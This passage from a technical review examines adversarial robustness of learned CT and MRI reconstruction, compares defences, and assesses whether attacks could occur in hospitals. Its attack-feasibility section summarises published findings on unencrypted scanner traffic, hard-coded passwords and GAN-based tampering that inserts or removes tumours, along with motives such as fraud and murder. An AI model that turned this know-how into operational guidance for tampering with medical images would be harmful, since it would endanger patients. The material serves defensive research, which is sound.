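**Noise in training.** Genzel and colleagues found that a U-Net trained without noise magnified barely visible distortions in the CT phantom, and they suspected that noise-free training caused the failures Antun and colleagues reported. Noise-free training cannot explain the chest results, because those networks were trained on noisy sinograms. The variety of the noise may still matter, though neither experiment isolates its effect. Genzel and colleagues trained their networks on noise of many strengths, while the chest networks were trained on noise from one dose level and then tested with attacks that added as much as three times that disturbance.

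Gandikota and colleagues partly tested the effect of the number of measurements by including a dataset with fewer of them. Under the 1% attack, TV minimisation led the four networks by 4.1 to 15.7 dB on the full data and by 2.4 to 7.1 dB on the reduced data, and its lead over each network narrowed. This is consistent with a smaller gap in Genzel and colleagues' experiment, which had fewer measurements per pixel than the full chest scans. However, the networks used on the reduced data were different trained copies, which could have caused some of the change.

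Both teams attacked a U-Net that post-processes an FBP image, so the type of network does not explain their different results. The two U-Nets must differ in some important way in their details or training, because they responded differently to their perturbations. In the phantom, the artefacts were already in the FBP image. On chest CT, the perturbation that Gandikota and colleagues computed for FBP-Unet at the 2.5% bound caused a typical pixel error of 8% in the FBP image and 25% in the network's output, so the network tripled the error.

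Even the two unrolled networks differed by almost 12 dB under the 1% attack on the full chest data. Genzel and colleagues had cautioned that they were not claiming every learned method was stable.

The most plausible remaining reasons are the scale of the perturbations, the range of noise in training and the difficulty of the images, with the number of measurements as a contributor. A direct test would take little work by the standards of this field. Both teams published their code, so a researcher could train the U-Net of Genzel and colleagues on LoDoPaB-CT, once with photon noise at one dose and once with noise of many strengths, and attack both copies within the same perturbation limit.

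### Separate weaknesses in MRI

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, attacked four MRI reconstruction methods. Two were trained networks, a U-Net and the unrolled VarNet. The third was ConvDecoder, an untrained network fitted to each scan separately. The fourth was ℓ1-minimisation, a classical method related to TV minimisation. It looks for an image with few significant coefficients after a wavelet transform, which splits the image into details of different sizes.

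To attack the classical method, they avoided unrolling it and searched for the image x and the perturbation z together. They minimised this sum:

½‖Ax − (Au + z)‖² + λ‖Hx‖₁ − β‖x − u‖²

H is the wavelet transform, and A here is the MRI scanner model. The first two terms are the ordinary reconstruction problem for the perturbed data. The last term favours images far from the true image u, so the search moves toward perturbations that pull the reconstruction away from u. After a few steps, they kept z, discarded x, and ran the ordinary reconstruction on the perturbed data to see the real effect.

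The experiment used ten knee images, with about a quarter of the usual measurements and perturbations of up to 8% of the total size of the data. Every method was vulnerable to the perturbations made for it. Those made for the U-Net had only a mild effect on ℓ1-minimisation, as Antun and colleagues had seen. But those made for ℓ1-minimisation damaged that method badly and had only a mild effect on the U-Net.

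In CT, by contrast, the perturbations that Gandikota and colleagues computed for classical methods also worked against every network they tested. This is probably because all CT methods have to recover the same faintly recorded detail, whereas MRI methods are more likely to differ in how they fill in the data the scanner skipped.

Darestani and colleagues declined to rank the methods by stability. In their results, ConvDecoder looked slightly more robust than the U-Net and ℓ1-minimisation, and VarNet looked slightly less robust. But the search for the worst perturbation may get closer to it for one method than for another, so a small difference in measured damage could be due to the search alone.

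The same caution applies to chest CT, but the gaps there are larger. Even under the stronger universal attacks, TV minimisation scored more than 4 dB higher than the best network at the 1% bound.

Darestani and colleagues also tested non-adversarial changes in the data. They trained or tuned the methods on one set of knee scans and tested them on knees scanned with another technique. They then trained or tuned on knees and tested on brains, and vice versa, and finally tested on the 100 images that were hardest to reconstruct. All methods lost a similar amount of quality, and the best method before a change usually remained the best after it. Even the classical method lost quality, because its penalty weight λ had been chosen on the original scans.

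The CT results of Abo Oraig are less favourable to learned methods. On chest slices with 30, 60 or 120 angles and three dose levels, the plug-and-play method scored from 0.93 dB below to 0.33 dB above TV minimisation tuned for each condition. On phantoms that did not resemble anatomy, it scored below TV minimisation in all six conditions. A phantom is a much bigger change than a different knee scan, which may account for part of the difference, and the method used a small plug-and-play network rather than VarNet.

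Assessments of this literature differ. In *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) found no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than classical ones. Two of these reviewers had worked on the study by Darestani and colleagues. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes existing work as leaning towards the view that classical methods are stable and networks are unstable, but without a consensus. Both assessments mainly concern MRI.

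### The answer depends on the attack

The best evidence suggests that standard networks are less stable than FBP and TV minimisation under whole-image attacks on low-dose chest CT. Gandikota and colleagues found this with four networks and two sets of measurements, and the result held when they used a longer search. The contrary CT evidence comes from a single phantom, attacked at a level the chest experiments did not test.

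The evidence does not show that learning generally makes reconstruction unstable. In MRI, Genzel and colleagues found networks that matched or beat TV minimisation, and Darestani and colleagues found no clear difference between learned and classical methods. Networks also differed widely on chest CT, which suggests that stability depends heavily on design and training. The commercial reconstructors used in hospitals could fall anywhere within that range or outside it.

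Classical methods have little or no advantage against localized attacks, since the attacks on lung nodules also succeeded every time against FBP and TV minimisation. Replacing a network with FBP would therefore do little to protect a patient from an attacker who wants to alter one nodule.

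## What makes a learned reconstructor more stable, and what does it cost?

Researchers have tried to make networks more stable by adding noise during training, training on adversarial examples, checking the reconstructed images against the measurements, and limiting how much the network can amplify a change in its input. Most of these methods make the reconstruction less sensitive to the faintest parts of the sinogram, which also carry fine detail.

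### Adding noise during training

In the two-pixel scanner described earlier, where f₂ = b/100, training on noise-free sinograms does not push a network to multiply f₂ by less than 100, because multiplying by 100 always gives the exact answer. Genzel and colleagues compare this to an "inverse crime", the term for testing a method on noise-free simulated data, where a very unstable formula can look perfect.

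Training on real scans can lead to the same mistake. To train networks for scans with few measurements, researchers often reconstruct a reference image from a full scan and use only some of that scan's measurements as the input. The reference fits those measurements, including their noise, so the network never learns that the two can be inconsistent.

The remedy is jittering, which adds fresh random noise to a sinogram each time the network trains on it and leaves the reference image unchanged. Suppose b is 0 in half of the training patients and 1 in the other half, and the added noise in f₂ is typically 0.005. The linear rule with the lowest average squared error then multiplies the difference between f₂ and its average by 50 instead of 100, which is the compromise described earlier.

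For CT, Genzel and colleagues trained two copies of a U-Net that cleans up FBP images made from 60 angles, one with noise of varying strength and the other without noise. Under attack, the copy trained without noise failed as described earlier, and the copy trained with noise did clearly better. They showed this with example images of ellipses, and measured the effect more fully on handwritten digits, using a different kind of simulated measurement. On the digits, the error of ItNet trained without noise rose sharply once the perturbation reached about 15% of the size of the data.

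Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, proved that jittering with the right amount of noise gives the best linear method for one simplified problem. The best method is the one with the lowest average squared error after an attacker has added the worst perturbation of size up to ε to each measurement. In the simplified problem, the device records the image directly, with noise, and every image is a combination of a limited number of known patterns. The best linear method keeps only the part of the data that is a combination of these patterns and multiplies it by a number below 1, which falls as ε grows.

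Their formulas show how much preparing for an attack raises the error on ordinary data. If the images have an average squared size of 1 and the noise that resembles the patterns has an average squared size of 0.04, the best multiplier with no attacker is 0.96, which gives an average squared error of 0.038. Preparing for an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the best multiplier to 0.85. This reduces the worst-case squared error by only about 7%, from 0.46 to 0.42, and raises the error on ordinary data by about a third, to 0.051. The gain is small because there is little instability to remove when the device records every pattern equally well.

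Jittering is generally not the best defence for problems like CT, which records fine detail more faintly than coarse detail. In a simulation with unequal singular values, however, Krainovic and colleagues found that it came close to the best. They then trained U-Nets to remove noise from photographs, sharpen blurred ones and reconstruct knee MRI scans from a quarter of the data. Jittering matched adversarial training at removing noise. On the other two tasks it made the networks more robust, but less so than adversarial training did. It tended to produce smoother images, which in a CT scan could mean losing faint texture. Training took about as long as usual, although the team had to find the right noise level for each task by trial. They did not test CT.

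Training with noise does not always make a network stable, as the attacks by Gandikota and colleagues showed. Krainovic and colleagues cite a similar result for a deblurring network, which remained sensitive after training with noise of constant strength. Noise of varying strength, which Genzel and colleagues used, may work better.

### Attacking the network while it trains

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the worst noise that an attacker can find. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, adapted it to reconstruction. In the notation used here, training looks for the network N that minimises the average over all training images u of

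‖N(Au) − u‖² + λ · max ‖N(Au + δ) − u‖², where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first term measures error on the clean sinogram, the second measures error on the most damaging sinogram nearby, and λ sets the balance between them. This is a min-max problem, because training minimises an error that the attacker maximises.

Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation, because the usual search needs many steps for every image and has to start again whenever the network changes. Raj and colleagues instead trained a second network, G, which takes a sinogram and directly outputs a perturbation for it. The two networks train in turn, G to raise the reconstruction error and N to lower it. At first N trains on clean sinograms only, because G can't learn useful perturbations against an untrained network and training would become unstable.

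For a purely linear method and a single perturbation shared by all images, Raj and colleagues solved the min-max problem exactly. The solution leaves the well-recorded channels alone and sets a common upper limit on the multipliers of the faintest ones. In the two-pixel scanner, with λ = 1 and images scaled to vary by about 1, the multiplier for f₂ becomes

0.01 / (0.01² + ε²/2)

If the attacker can change the data by ε = 0.01, the multiplier falls from 100 to 67. If ε is 0.1, it falls to 2, and the method barely uses b. Jittering, by contrast, also slightly lowers the multipliers of the well-recorded channels.

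Raj and colleagues tested adversarial training on CT using the post-processing network of Jin and colleagues. They computed 143-view sinograms from clinical CT images of 512 by 512 pixels, with 884 images for training and validation and 221 for testing. The reference images were FBP reconstructions from 1,000 views. They then attacked each trained network directly, searching for harmful changes to the sinogram by tracing their effect back through FBP. Under attack, the normally trained network produced streaks and other artefacts that were mostly absent from the adversarially trained network's images.

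This is only weak evidence for the method. Raj and colleagues showed the CT results as example images, without average errors for attacked or ordinary scans. Their training formula also uses the noise-free sinogram Au, so the normally trained network was probably trained on noise-free data too, which is an inverse crime. The comparison therefore can't show whether adversarial training improves on jittering, which needs much less computation.

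Raj and colleagues reported average errors only for handwritten digits and photographs of faces. On these, adversarial training gave lower errors than ordinary training at every perturbation size. With one type of measurement it even reduced the error on clean data, which the linear theory does not predict. They attribute this to better generalisation. In a related CT task, Balli and colleagues used adversarial training on their network that grades CT images and found no measurable loss in its ability to detect and locate signals.

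### Why fitting the data did not protect unrolled networks

Unrolled networks use the measured sinogram in every round, which might be expected to keep them close to the truth. ItNet, for example, follows each network step with

x ← x − λ · Aᵀ(Ax − f)

Here x is the current image and Aᵀ is back-projection. Genzel and colleagues found that this step could improve both accuracy and robustness. But on chest CT, Gandikota and colleagues found that one of the two unrolled networks was the most stable of the four and the other was the least stable.

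A data-consistency step corrects faintly recorded patterns slowly. With step size λ, it multiplies the error in a pattern by 1 − λs², where the singular value s measures how strongly the scan records that pattern. In simulated MRI, s is 1 for every recorded frequency, so a single step with λ = 1 removes all the error in the recorded part. In CT, a pattern 16 times finer than another has a singular value a quarter as large, so s² is 16 times smaller. A step that fully corrects the coarse pattern removes only a sixteenth of the error in the fine one, and 52% of that error remains after ten such steps. The learned parts of the reconstructor can speed this up, but stability then depends on what they learned.

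The other reason is that the step compares the image with the attacked sinogram, the only one available. If the step worked perfectly, it would reproduce the attacker's changes in the image. FBP has the same weakness.

Fitting the data doesn't guarantee stability in MRI either, even though MRI doesn't have the first problem. Heckel and colleagues cite a study in which unrolled variational networks were as sensitive to perturbations as U-Nets.

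### Combining a network with sparsity

*Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*, which Wu, Hu and colleagues published in its final form in 2022, describes a hybrid called ACID (analytic compressed iterative deep reconstruction). It combines a trained network, a penalty on complicated images and repeated checks against the data. In each round the software

1. computes the sinogram of the current image and subtracts it from the measured one;
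2. gives a scaled copy of this remainder to the network, which turns it into a correction image, and adds the correction to the current image;
3. transforms the image into a form in which ordinary anatomy has few large values, such as the jumps between neighbouring pixels, and removes the small values.

All the rounds of an unrolled network are trained together, whereas ACID puts an already trained network inside a loop. In principle, this could stabilise a network that a hospital already has. If the network invents a feature that affects the measurements, the mismatch appears in the next remainder. A feature in the null space leaves no mismatch, so only the third step can remove it, and only if the feature makes the image more complicated.

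Wu and colleagues support the method with a convergence analysis. It mainly assumes that the network's error never exceeds a fixed fraction, below one, of the true image's size. If that fraction is 20%, the remaining error is at most 20% after one round, 4% after two and 0.8% after three. They checked the assumption on the networks that Antun and colleagues had attacked. For Med-50, the CT network, the error was 2.9% of the image's size. For one MRI network under the strongest perturbation it was 86%, which still satisfies the assumption, although ten rounds at that rate would leave 22% of the error.

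After the first round, however, the network receives the sinogram of a remainder, which may consist mostly of streaks and noise that look nothing like the training images. Wu and colleagues checked the errors for whole images, not remainders. They suggest training on scaled copies of the data so that the network handles small inputs correctly, but a remainder also differs from a body in shape.

The analysis also treats back-projection as an approximate inverse of the scan and uses an approximate inverse for the TV step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and call the analysis initial, so it helps explain why ACID might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

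Wu and colleagues designed an attack on the whole ACID loop, which is a fairer test than reusing perturbations made for the network inside it. The attack searches for an image change e that maximises the effect of adding its projection, Ae, to the sinogram, and traces this effect back through every round. They report that ACID remained stable. They also measured the ratio of the change in the reconstructed image to the change in the patient. For the CT network Ell-50, attacks on 500 pairs of ellipse phantoms gave ratios of 0.47 to 0.64. With Ell-50 inside ACID, random noise of 11 to 30 Hounsfield units gave a ratio of at most 0.23.

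A low ratio is good if the change is noise, but if the change is a real difference between two patients, a ratio of 0.5 means the method shows only half of it. A method that produced the same image for every patient would score 0. Ell-50 is the network that failed to show the card symbols Antun and colleagues inserted.

Raj and colleagues had already explained why attacks that change the image and pass it through the scanner model can miss the worst case. In the two-pixel scanner, a change of 0.01 in b alters f₂ by 0.0001, and exact reconstruction returns the same harmless 0.01. But changing f₂ directly by 0.01 changes the reconstructed b by 1, an error that an attack through the scanner model cannot produce at its true size. Such an attack also cannot produce sinogram changes that match no image, which account for at least 381,956 of the 513,000 independent directions on LoDoPaB-CT. ACID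 therefore still needs to be tested against attacks that perturb the sinogram directly.

*Data Consistent CT Reconstruction from Insufficient Data with Learned Prior Images* (Huang, Preuhs and colleagues, 2020) presents a simpler hybrid for scans with missing measurements. It makes an initial image with a U-Net, simulates the missing rays from that image, and then reconstructs the final image from all the rays with a method based on total variation (TV). When the data are noisy, this last step has to fit the measured rays ten times more closely than the simulated ones.

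Huang, Preuhs and colleagues tested their hybrid method on simulated scans from 17 patients, each time training on the others. In scans where the patient was too wide for the detector, the average error inside the field of view was 24 Hounsfield units, compared with 55 for the U-Net alone. The U-Net also produced two false lesions in or near the liver, even without noise in the data, and the hybrid removed both. This is good evidence that measured data can correct a network's errors. However, the study did not perturb the measurements, so it doesn't show whether the hybrid resists attacks. A method that fits the measured rays closely would also fit an attacker's changes to them.

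### Limiting how much a network can magnify

A more direct approach is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, which for a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Twenty layers that can each magnify a change by a factor of 1.2 can together magnify it by up to 38. If each layer's constant is at most 1, the network can't magnify a change, and using it to clean up an FBP image gives a method whose Lipschitz constant is no larger than FBP's.

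The limit reduces what the network can repair. Suppose FBP blurs two slightly different nodules until their images differ by half as much as they should. Restoring the difference means doubling it, which a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 cannot do. More generally, if the complete reconstruction method has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, it can show a lesion d at no more than L · ‖Ad‖/‖d‖ of its true magnitude in the image.

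Raj and colleagues compared adversarial training with Parseval networks, whose training encourages each layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. On images of digits and faces, the Parseval networks produced strong artefacts under larger perturbations, and the adversarially trained networks did much better. Because training did not enforce the limit, this doesn't show how a strictly limited network would perform.

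*Prompting Lipschitz-constrained network for multiple-in-one sparse-view CT reconstruction* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PromptCT, an unrolled CT method that uses a network called LipNet in every round. LipNet applies learned filters, shrinks the small results towards zero and converts the rest back into an image. Shi, Jiang and colleagues designed it to avoid the loss of image quality that they say earlier limits on a network's weights caused. PromptCT also receives a map of the angles in use, so one trained model handles 60, 90, 120 and 180 views. It outperformed the methods they compared it with on simulated and real data.

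The PromptCT paper proves that LipNet has a Lipschitz constant and that PromptCT's iterative algorithm converges. Neither result establishes that the reconstruction is robust to small changes in its input. The paper's definition accepts any finite Lipschitz constant, however large, so the proof doesn't by itself rule out severe magnification of those changes. Convergence means that the image settles as the iterations continue, but the algorithm can settle on a very different image after a small change in the sinogram. The paper's stated aims were image quality, storage and convergence, and its main results do not include attacks.

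A similar caution applies to *Taming Neural Fields with a Frequency-Lipschitz Curriculum for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction* (2026). A neural field is a small network, fitted to a single scan, that takes a position in the body and returns the attenuation there. The method starts with a tight Lipschitz limit and relaxes it, so that coarse structures appear first and artefacts are less likely to enter the image. On four public datasets, its quality was competitive and fitting took much less time. But the limit controls how fast attenuation can change from one position to the next, which makes the image smooth without bounding how much it changes when the sinogram does.

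### Learned penalties with a proof of stability

Another approach keeps the classical search for an image u that minimises

½‖Au − f‖² + R(u)

and learns the penalty R from data. Such a learned regulariser can come with a real guarantee if R is sufficiently convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount m. Compare two sinograms that differ by Δf, and let Δu be the difference between their images:

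1. At each minimum, the slopes of the two terms cancel, so Aᵀ(Au − f) + ∇R(u) = 0.
2. Subtracting one of these equations from the other and taking the inner product with Δu gives ‖AΔu‖² − ⟨AΔu, Δf⟩ + ⟨Δ∇R, Δu⟩ = 0, where Δ∇R is the difference between the two slopes of R.
3. The curvature of R makes the last term at least m‖Δu‖², so m‖Δu‖² ≤ ⟨AΔu, Δf⟩ − ‖AΔu‖².
4. The right-hand side is never more than ‖Δf‖²/4, whatever AΔu is.

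The image therefore changes by at most ‖Δf‖ / (2√m). The bound doesn't depend on the scanner and holds for every perturbation, so nobody has to search for the worst one.

del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser (2022), in *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms*, derived a more precise version for the classical penalty λ‖u‖², where m is 2λ. With m = 0.0001, the two-pixel scanner reaches the bound exactly, and the multiplier for f₂ is 50. They note that a larger λ makes the method more stable but also biases the image more. They also studied penalties that add up the p-th powers of the values, and they showed that the same kind of stability holds locally for p above 1 and up to 2. At p = 1, which includes penalties related to TV, the guarantee needs a strict condition on the scanner.

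The drawback of a convex penalty is that it can't describe anatomy very precisely. The average of two real chests is usually not a realistic chest, yet its convex penalty can never be higher than both of theirs. Richer learned penalties are not convex, so the stability proof doesn't apply to them. The CT figures for learned regularisation, such as those of Abo Oraig for a plug-and-play method, come from methods without such a guarantee.

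Colbrook, Antun and Hansen instead developed FIRENETs, unrolled networks with proven stability. Their proof requires the conditions mentioned earlier, which suit Fourier imaging, and does not cover low-dose CT.

### How the remedies compare

A fair test of a defence needs an attack computed against the defended method, because a perturbation made for the undefended network can miss the defended method's weaknesses.

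| Remedy | Proof | Test on CT | Effect on ordinary images | Attack on the defended method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jittering | best linear defence, for denoising only | fewer artefacts in example phantoms, 60 views | smoother outside CT; no CT figure | yes |
| Adversarial training | exact solution for a linear method | fewer streaks in example images, 143 views | no CT figure; lower or similar error on digits and faces | yes |
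| ACID | convergence, under several approximations | stable under attack, according to its developers | several network runs per image | yes, but only through changes to the image |
| Network image plus TV | none | error of 24 instead of 55 Hounsfield units on truncated scans | better than the network alone | no |
| PromptCT | a finite Lipschitz constant, and convergence | better images than competing methods, 60 to 180 views | no loss reported | none reported |
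| Strongly convex learned penalty | a bound for every perturbation | none with the guarantee | more bias as the bound tightens | not needed for the bound |

The remedies with the strongest proofs have the least evidence on CT. None of these CT tests compares two of the remedies on the same scans, and the tests that include an adversarial attack report example images or ratios rather than average errors over a set of patients. Jittering is the easiest to recommend for now because it adds almost no computation to training, but its benefit on chest CT at realistic noise levels has not been measured.

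None of the remedies is likely to stop a localized attack that adds the sinogram of a false nodule, because anything that makes the false nodule fainter also makes a real one fainter.

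## Could a worst-case disturbance occur in a hospital?

Researchers in the attack experiments could change the sinogram freely, but in a hospital a harmful disturbance would have to be added deliberately or arise by chance from noise or a fault. A deliberate attack on raw data is possible in principle, but altering the finished images is easier, and in tests radiologists have failed to notice such changes. Photon noise has practically no chance of reproducing a worst-case perturbation. The risk from detector faults, movement and metal is harder to judge, because their errors form patterns.

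### From the detector to the radiologist's screen

The detector turns X-rays into numbers, and a computer beside the scanner corrects these readings and reconstructs images from them. The scanner's workstation, typically a Windows PC, sends the images to the hospital's image archive, where radiologists open them. The raw measurements normally stay on the scanner.

An attacker would need control of the scanner's own computers to change the raw data before reconstruction begins, which leaves little time to compute a worst-case disturbance. The attacks that Gandikota and colleagues computed for individual scans took 100 reconstructions per slice. Learned primal-dual takes 0.6 seconds per reconstruction, so such an attack would take a minute per slice, not counting the backward passes, and a chest scan can have hundreds of slices. The attacker would also need a working copy of the reconstruction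 method.

An attacker using a universal perturbation computed for filtered back-projection (FBP) would not need to run the search or know the network. But Gandikota and colleagues computed theirs for parallel beams and flat slices, so an attacker would have to recompute it for a scanner that sends out a cone of rays as the patient moves through it.

An attacker using these shortcuts needs less knowledge but the same access. The shortcuts also ruin the whole image, so staff would probably notice and repeat the scan. The delay and second dose of radiation would harm the patient, but disabling the hospital's computers would be a simpler way to disrupt it. To change one nodule unnoticed, the attacker would still need the patient's sinogram and the nodule's position.

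### Do passwords protect the scanner?

Heckel and colleagues consider adversarial attacks a minor concern for clinical MRI, because the scanners are typically closed systems that require a password. The argument should apply equally to CT, but they make it in a single sentence and cite no evidence.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) give reasons to doubt that passwords are enough. They point out that CT scanners rarely receive software updates, and that in 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security disclosed security flaws in a line of Philips CT scanners, including passwords built into the software. With a hospital's permission, they connected a device to the network beside a CT scanner and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. They could read the scan because the network traffic was not effectively encrypted. The supplier of the archive software, which had more than 2,000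 installations, told them hospitals did not normally encrypt this traffic.

This evidence comes from one hospital several years ago, and security there and elsewhere may have improved. The test showed that an intruder could intercept finished images on their way to the archive, but not that the intruder could have changed the raw measurements inside the scanner.

### Altering the finished scan

The CT-GAN study tested whether altered images would deceive the people who read them. The software blanks out a small block of a finished three-dimensional scan and fills it in with a neural network. That network was trained against a second one that tried to tell its results from real tissue. One version was trained on nodules 10 to 16 mm across and adds cancers, while another was trained on nodules under 3 mm and replaces cancers with healthy-looking tissue. Both used the collection of chest scans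 that was later used to make LoDoPaB-CT.

Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 80 complete scans without knowing that anyone had altered them, spending about ten minutes on each. A lung cancer detection program that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 analyzed the same scans. The table shows how often each found cancer in a patient.

| Scans | Number | Radiologists found cancer | Program found cancer |
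|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, unaltered | 10 | 0 of 30 readings | 0 of 10 |
| Cancer, unaltered | 10 | 29 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |
| Cancer added | 30 | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed | 30 | 9 of 90 readings | 4 of 30 |

The radiologists read almost all the real scans correctly and almost all the altered ones incorrectly. They agreed that about a third of the patients with added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed some follow-up. Mirsky and colleagues report success rates of 99.2% for adding cancer and 95.8% for removing it, but the removal rate is 90% when the radiologists' readings are counted by patient.

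The radiologists then read 20 more scans, knowing about the attack. The attack still succeeded for 70% of the added cancers and 90% of the removed ones, according to the paper's results (its introduction gives 60% and 87%). The radiologists recognised added cancers with 61% accuracy and removals with 39%, and they mistook some real nodules for fakes.

The realism of the altered tissue mattered. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted copies of real cancers into ten scans without using the network, one of the radiologists identified all ten as altered but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. There were few readers, but the effect was so large that a bigger group would probably not change the conclusion.

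Mirsky and colleagues list possible motives, including insurance fraud, sabotaging research, making a political candidate appear ill, demanding a ransom to reveal which scans are false, and murder. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the hospital test was an authorised demonstration.

For almost all of these purposes, changing the finished image is easier than changing the sinogram. Images pass through the archive, the hospital network and the radiologists' computers, whereas the raw data seldom leave the scanner. The attacker does not need to know how the scanner reconstructs images, and the change does not have to be tiny. CT-GAN altered whole three-dimensional scans and deceived human readers, neither of which Gandikota and colleagues attempted. Tampering after reconstruction works equally well on images from FBP, so learned reconstruction does not create this risk.

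An attack on the raw data has the advantage of being harder to detect. The standard file format for medical images allows a scanner to add a digital signature, so software can detect later changes. Mirsky and colleagues recommended this defence but had not seen a hospital archive use it. Even if hospitals adopted it, the scanner would sign an image made from an altered sinogram as genuine, and reconstructing the raw data again would reproduce the false nodule.

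### Could photon noise do the same damage?

Photon noise disturbs every sinogram, and its total size (Euclidean norm) is larger than that of the attack that ruined learned primal-dual's images. A typical error of 1.5% of the data range L in each of 513,000 entries gives a norm of about 10.7 L, while the perturbation computed for learned primal-dual at the 1% bound had a norm of about 6.8 L.

The noise is harmless to the network because typically only 1/716 of its total size, here about 0.015 L, lies along the direction of the attack. To match the attack, that component would have to be about 450 times its typical size. If the noise followed a bell curve, the probability of this would be roughly 1 in 10^44,000. Photon noise follows a bell curve only approximately and is stronger in some beams than in others, so the exponent is rough, but no realistic correction would make such an event likely.

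A network may have many harmful directions, which gives noise more chances to cause errors. The noise's combined component along k directions grows with the square root of k, and it would reach the size of the attack only if about 200,000 directions, two fifths of the total, were all as harmful as the attack. A network with that many weaknesses would fail on almost every ordinary scan, but learned primal-dual had the best average score on those scans.

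Random noise can easily add or hide a very small finding, though it will not ruin an image the way an attack does. The faint 3 mm nodule in the earlier calculation has a signal of 1.4 standard deviations, so at any given place in the lung, noise alone produces a signal at least that strong about 8% of the time. For the 7 mm nodule, the probability is about one in 3.5 million.

### The argument that harmful perturbations are not rare

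In their 2019 preprint, Antun and colleagues left open whether harmful artefacts are rare and called for large empirical tests. In the version published in 2020, they concluded that such artefacts are "not necessarily rare events". They based this mainly on their MRI experiment, in which an artefact remained after they added random noise a quarter of the size of the perturbation.

Random noise has almost no component along the perturbation, so it can neither produce nor cancel the perturbation. The artefact persists when noise is added, which shows that an attack would still work on a noisy scanner, but not that noise alone would cause the artefact.

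Gottschling and colleagues offer more direct evidence in the first version of their 2020 paper. They drew 100 patterns of Gaussian noise with an average of zero, added each to an image, simulated the MRI scan, and picked by eye the pattern that caused the largest artefact. They repeated this with 20 new patterns, and then with just one. Each time, the network's image contained a false dark area. Since a single draw was enough, the artefact was probably not extremely rare for that image and that noise level. But they tested only one image and one MRI network, and picking patterns by eye does not measure how often the artefact occurs. The result suggests that the network was sensitive in many directions at once, which the calculation above rules out for the chest CT networks at ordinary noise levels.

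### Faults that form patterns

The calculation for photon noise assumes that errors in different measurements are unrelated, but faults in a scanner are often related, and some repeat in every scan. Gottschling and colleagues proved that failure is nearly certain under conditions that include noise with a nonzero average, which a repeated fault can produce. They illustrated this with AUTOMAP, a fully learned MRI network, by computing worst-case noise for one image and using it to set the average of random noise added to another. The resulting artefacts were severe, but a practitioner could easily recognise them as a failure because they did not look like anatomy.

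A detector element that reads slightly too high does so at every angle. In a sinogram of 1,000 angles by 513 beams, this error appears as a straight line, which FBP turns into a ring. Errors of this kind span only 513 of the sinogram's 513,000 dimensions. If a harmful direction had no special relation to the detector, about 3% of its L2 norm would lie within those 513 dimensions. Detector drift could then match the harmful direction up to 23 times better than random noise of the same norm, but the match would still be poor.

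Detector drift is a more plausible cause of a near-worst-case disturbance than photon noise, because some harmful disturbances match errors that a detector can produce. If neighbouring detector elements read alternately too high and too low, the resulting error is the sinogram of a set of fine concentric rings. The scanner records fine patterns faintly, so any method that restores fine detail will magnify this error. Regular calibration keeps such errors small, and staff can recognise rings in an FBP image, but a network might turn them into something that looks like tissue.

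If a patient moves halfway through a scan, the later angles show the body in a slightly different position, and no single image fits all the measurements. The largest errors are at the edges of dense structures. If a rib moves into the path of a beam through 20 cm of soft tissue and replaces 1 cm of it with bone that attenuates twice as strongly, the total attenuation rises by 5%. This relative change is as large as that of the strongest attack on the chest scans, but it affects far fewer beams.

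Metal causes the largest errors. If an implant raises a beam's total attenuation to 10, an average of only about 0.2 of every 4,096 photons sent reach the detector. The detector usually counts none, and because the logarithm of zero has no finite value, the software has to substitute a number. This leaves a band of grossly wrong measurements through the sinogram. A network's resistance to small adversarial perturbations is weak evidence of how it handles such errors.

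Antun and colleagues name patient movement, differences in anatomy and equipment faults as possible sources of harmful perturbations, and say that estimating their probability may be very difficult. They did not test any of the three. The disturbance need not come from the machine, because a healthy but slightly unusual body also changes the sinogram in a structured way. The probability of serious errors from these sources depends on how real faults are distributed and on whether the training data included them, so it can't be calculated from geometry alone.

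### Commercial reconstructors

Attacks on commercial products would provide more useful evidence than any of these estimates, but in the main CT studies, Huang, Antun, Raj, Genzel, Wu, Gandikota and their colleagues all attacked research networks, mostly with full access to the parameters. Many commercial designs are secret, which makes an attack harder but also prevents outside researchers from running the same tests on products that hospitals use.

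It is uncertain whether a perturbation computed for FBP would degrade a commercial network's images as it did those of the research networks. The manufacturer may have trained its network on real scans from its own machines, including their faults, and may combine it with corrections that research code lacks. But it could also have made the network less stable to get sharper images.

There is some evidence, though from MRI, that a commercial reconstruction product can introduce plausible errors in ordinary use, without an attacker, even when it improves overall image quality. Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a learned reconstruction product, on accelerated brain scans. Image quality matched or exceeded that of standard scans in 95.7% of the sequences, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. In two patients, false signals in the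 temporal lobes could have passed for disease, and the evaluators ruled out lesions by checking other images from the same examinations. The evaluation did not test small disturbances of the measurements, and it did not isolate the effect of the network because the accelerated scans also recorded less data than the standard ones.

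## Do learned low-dose images lose or invent findings when nobody attacks them?

Learned low-dose images do both, but researchers have measured lost findings much better than invented ones. In studies of liver CT, radiologists who read reduced-dose images from commercial learned reconstructors missed many small tumours that they found at standard dose. In the one study that also tested a classical method at the same reduced dose, radiologists missed about as many tumours with it, so the network had not made up for the missing photons. The evidence for invented findings consists mostly of single images and MRI cases.

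### Why a plausible error can be worse than a large one

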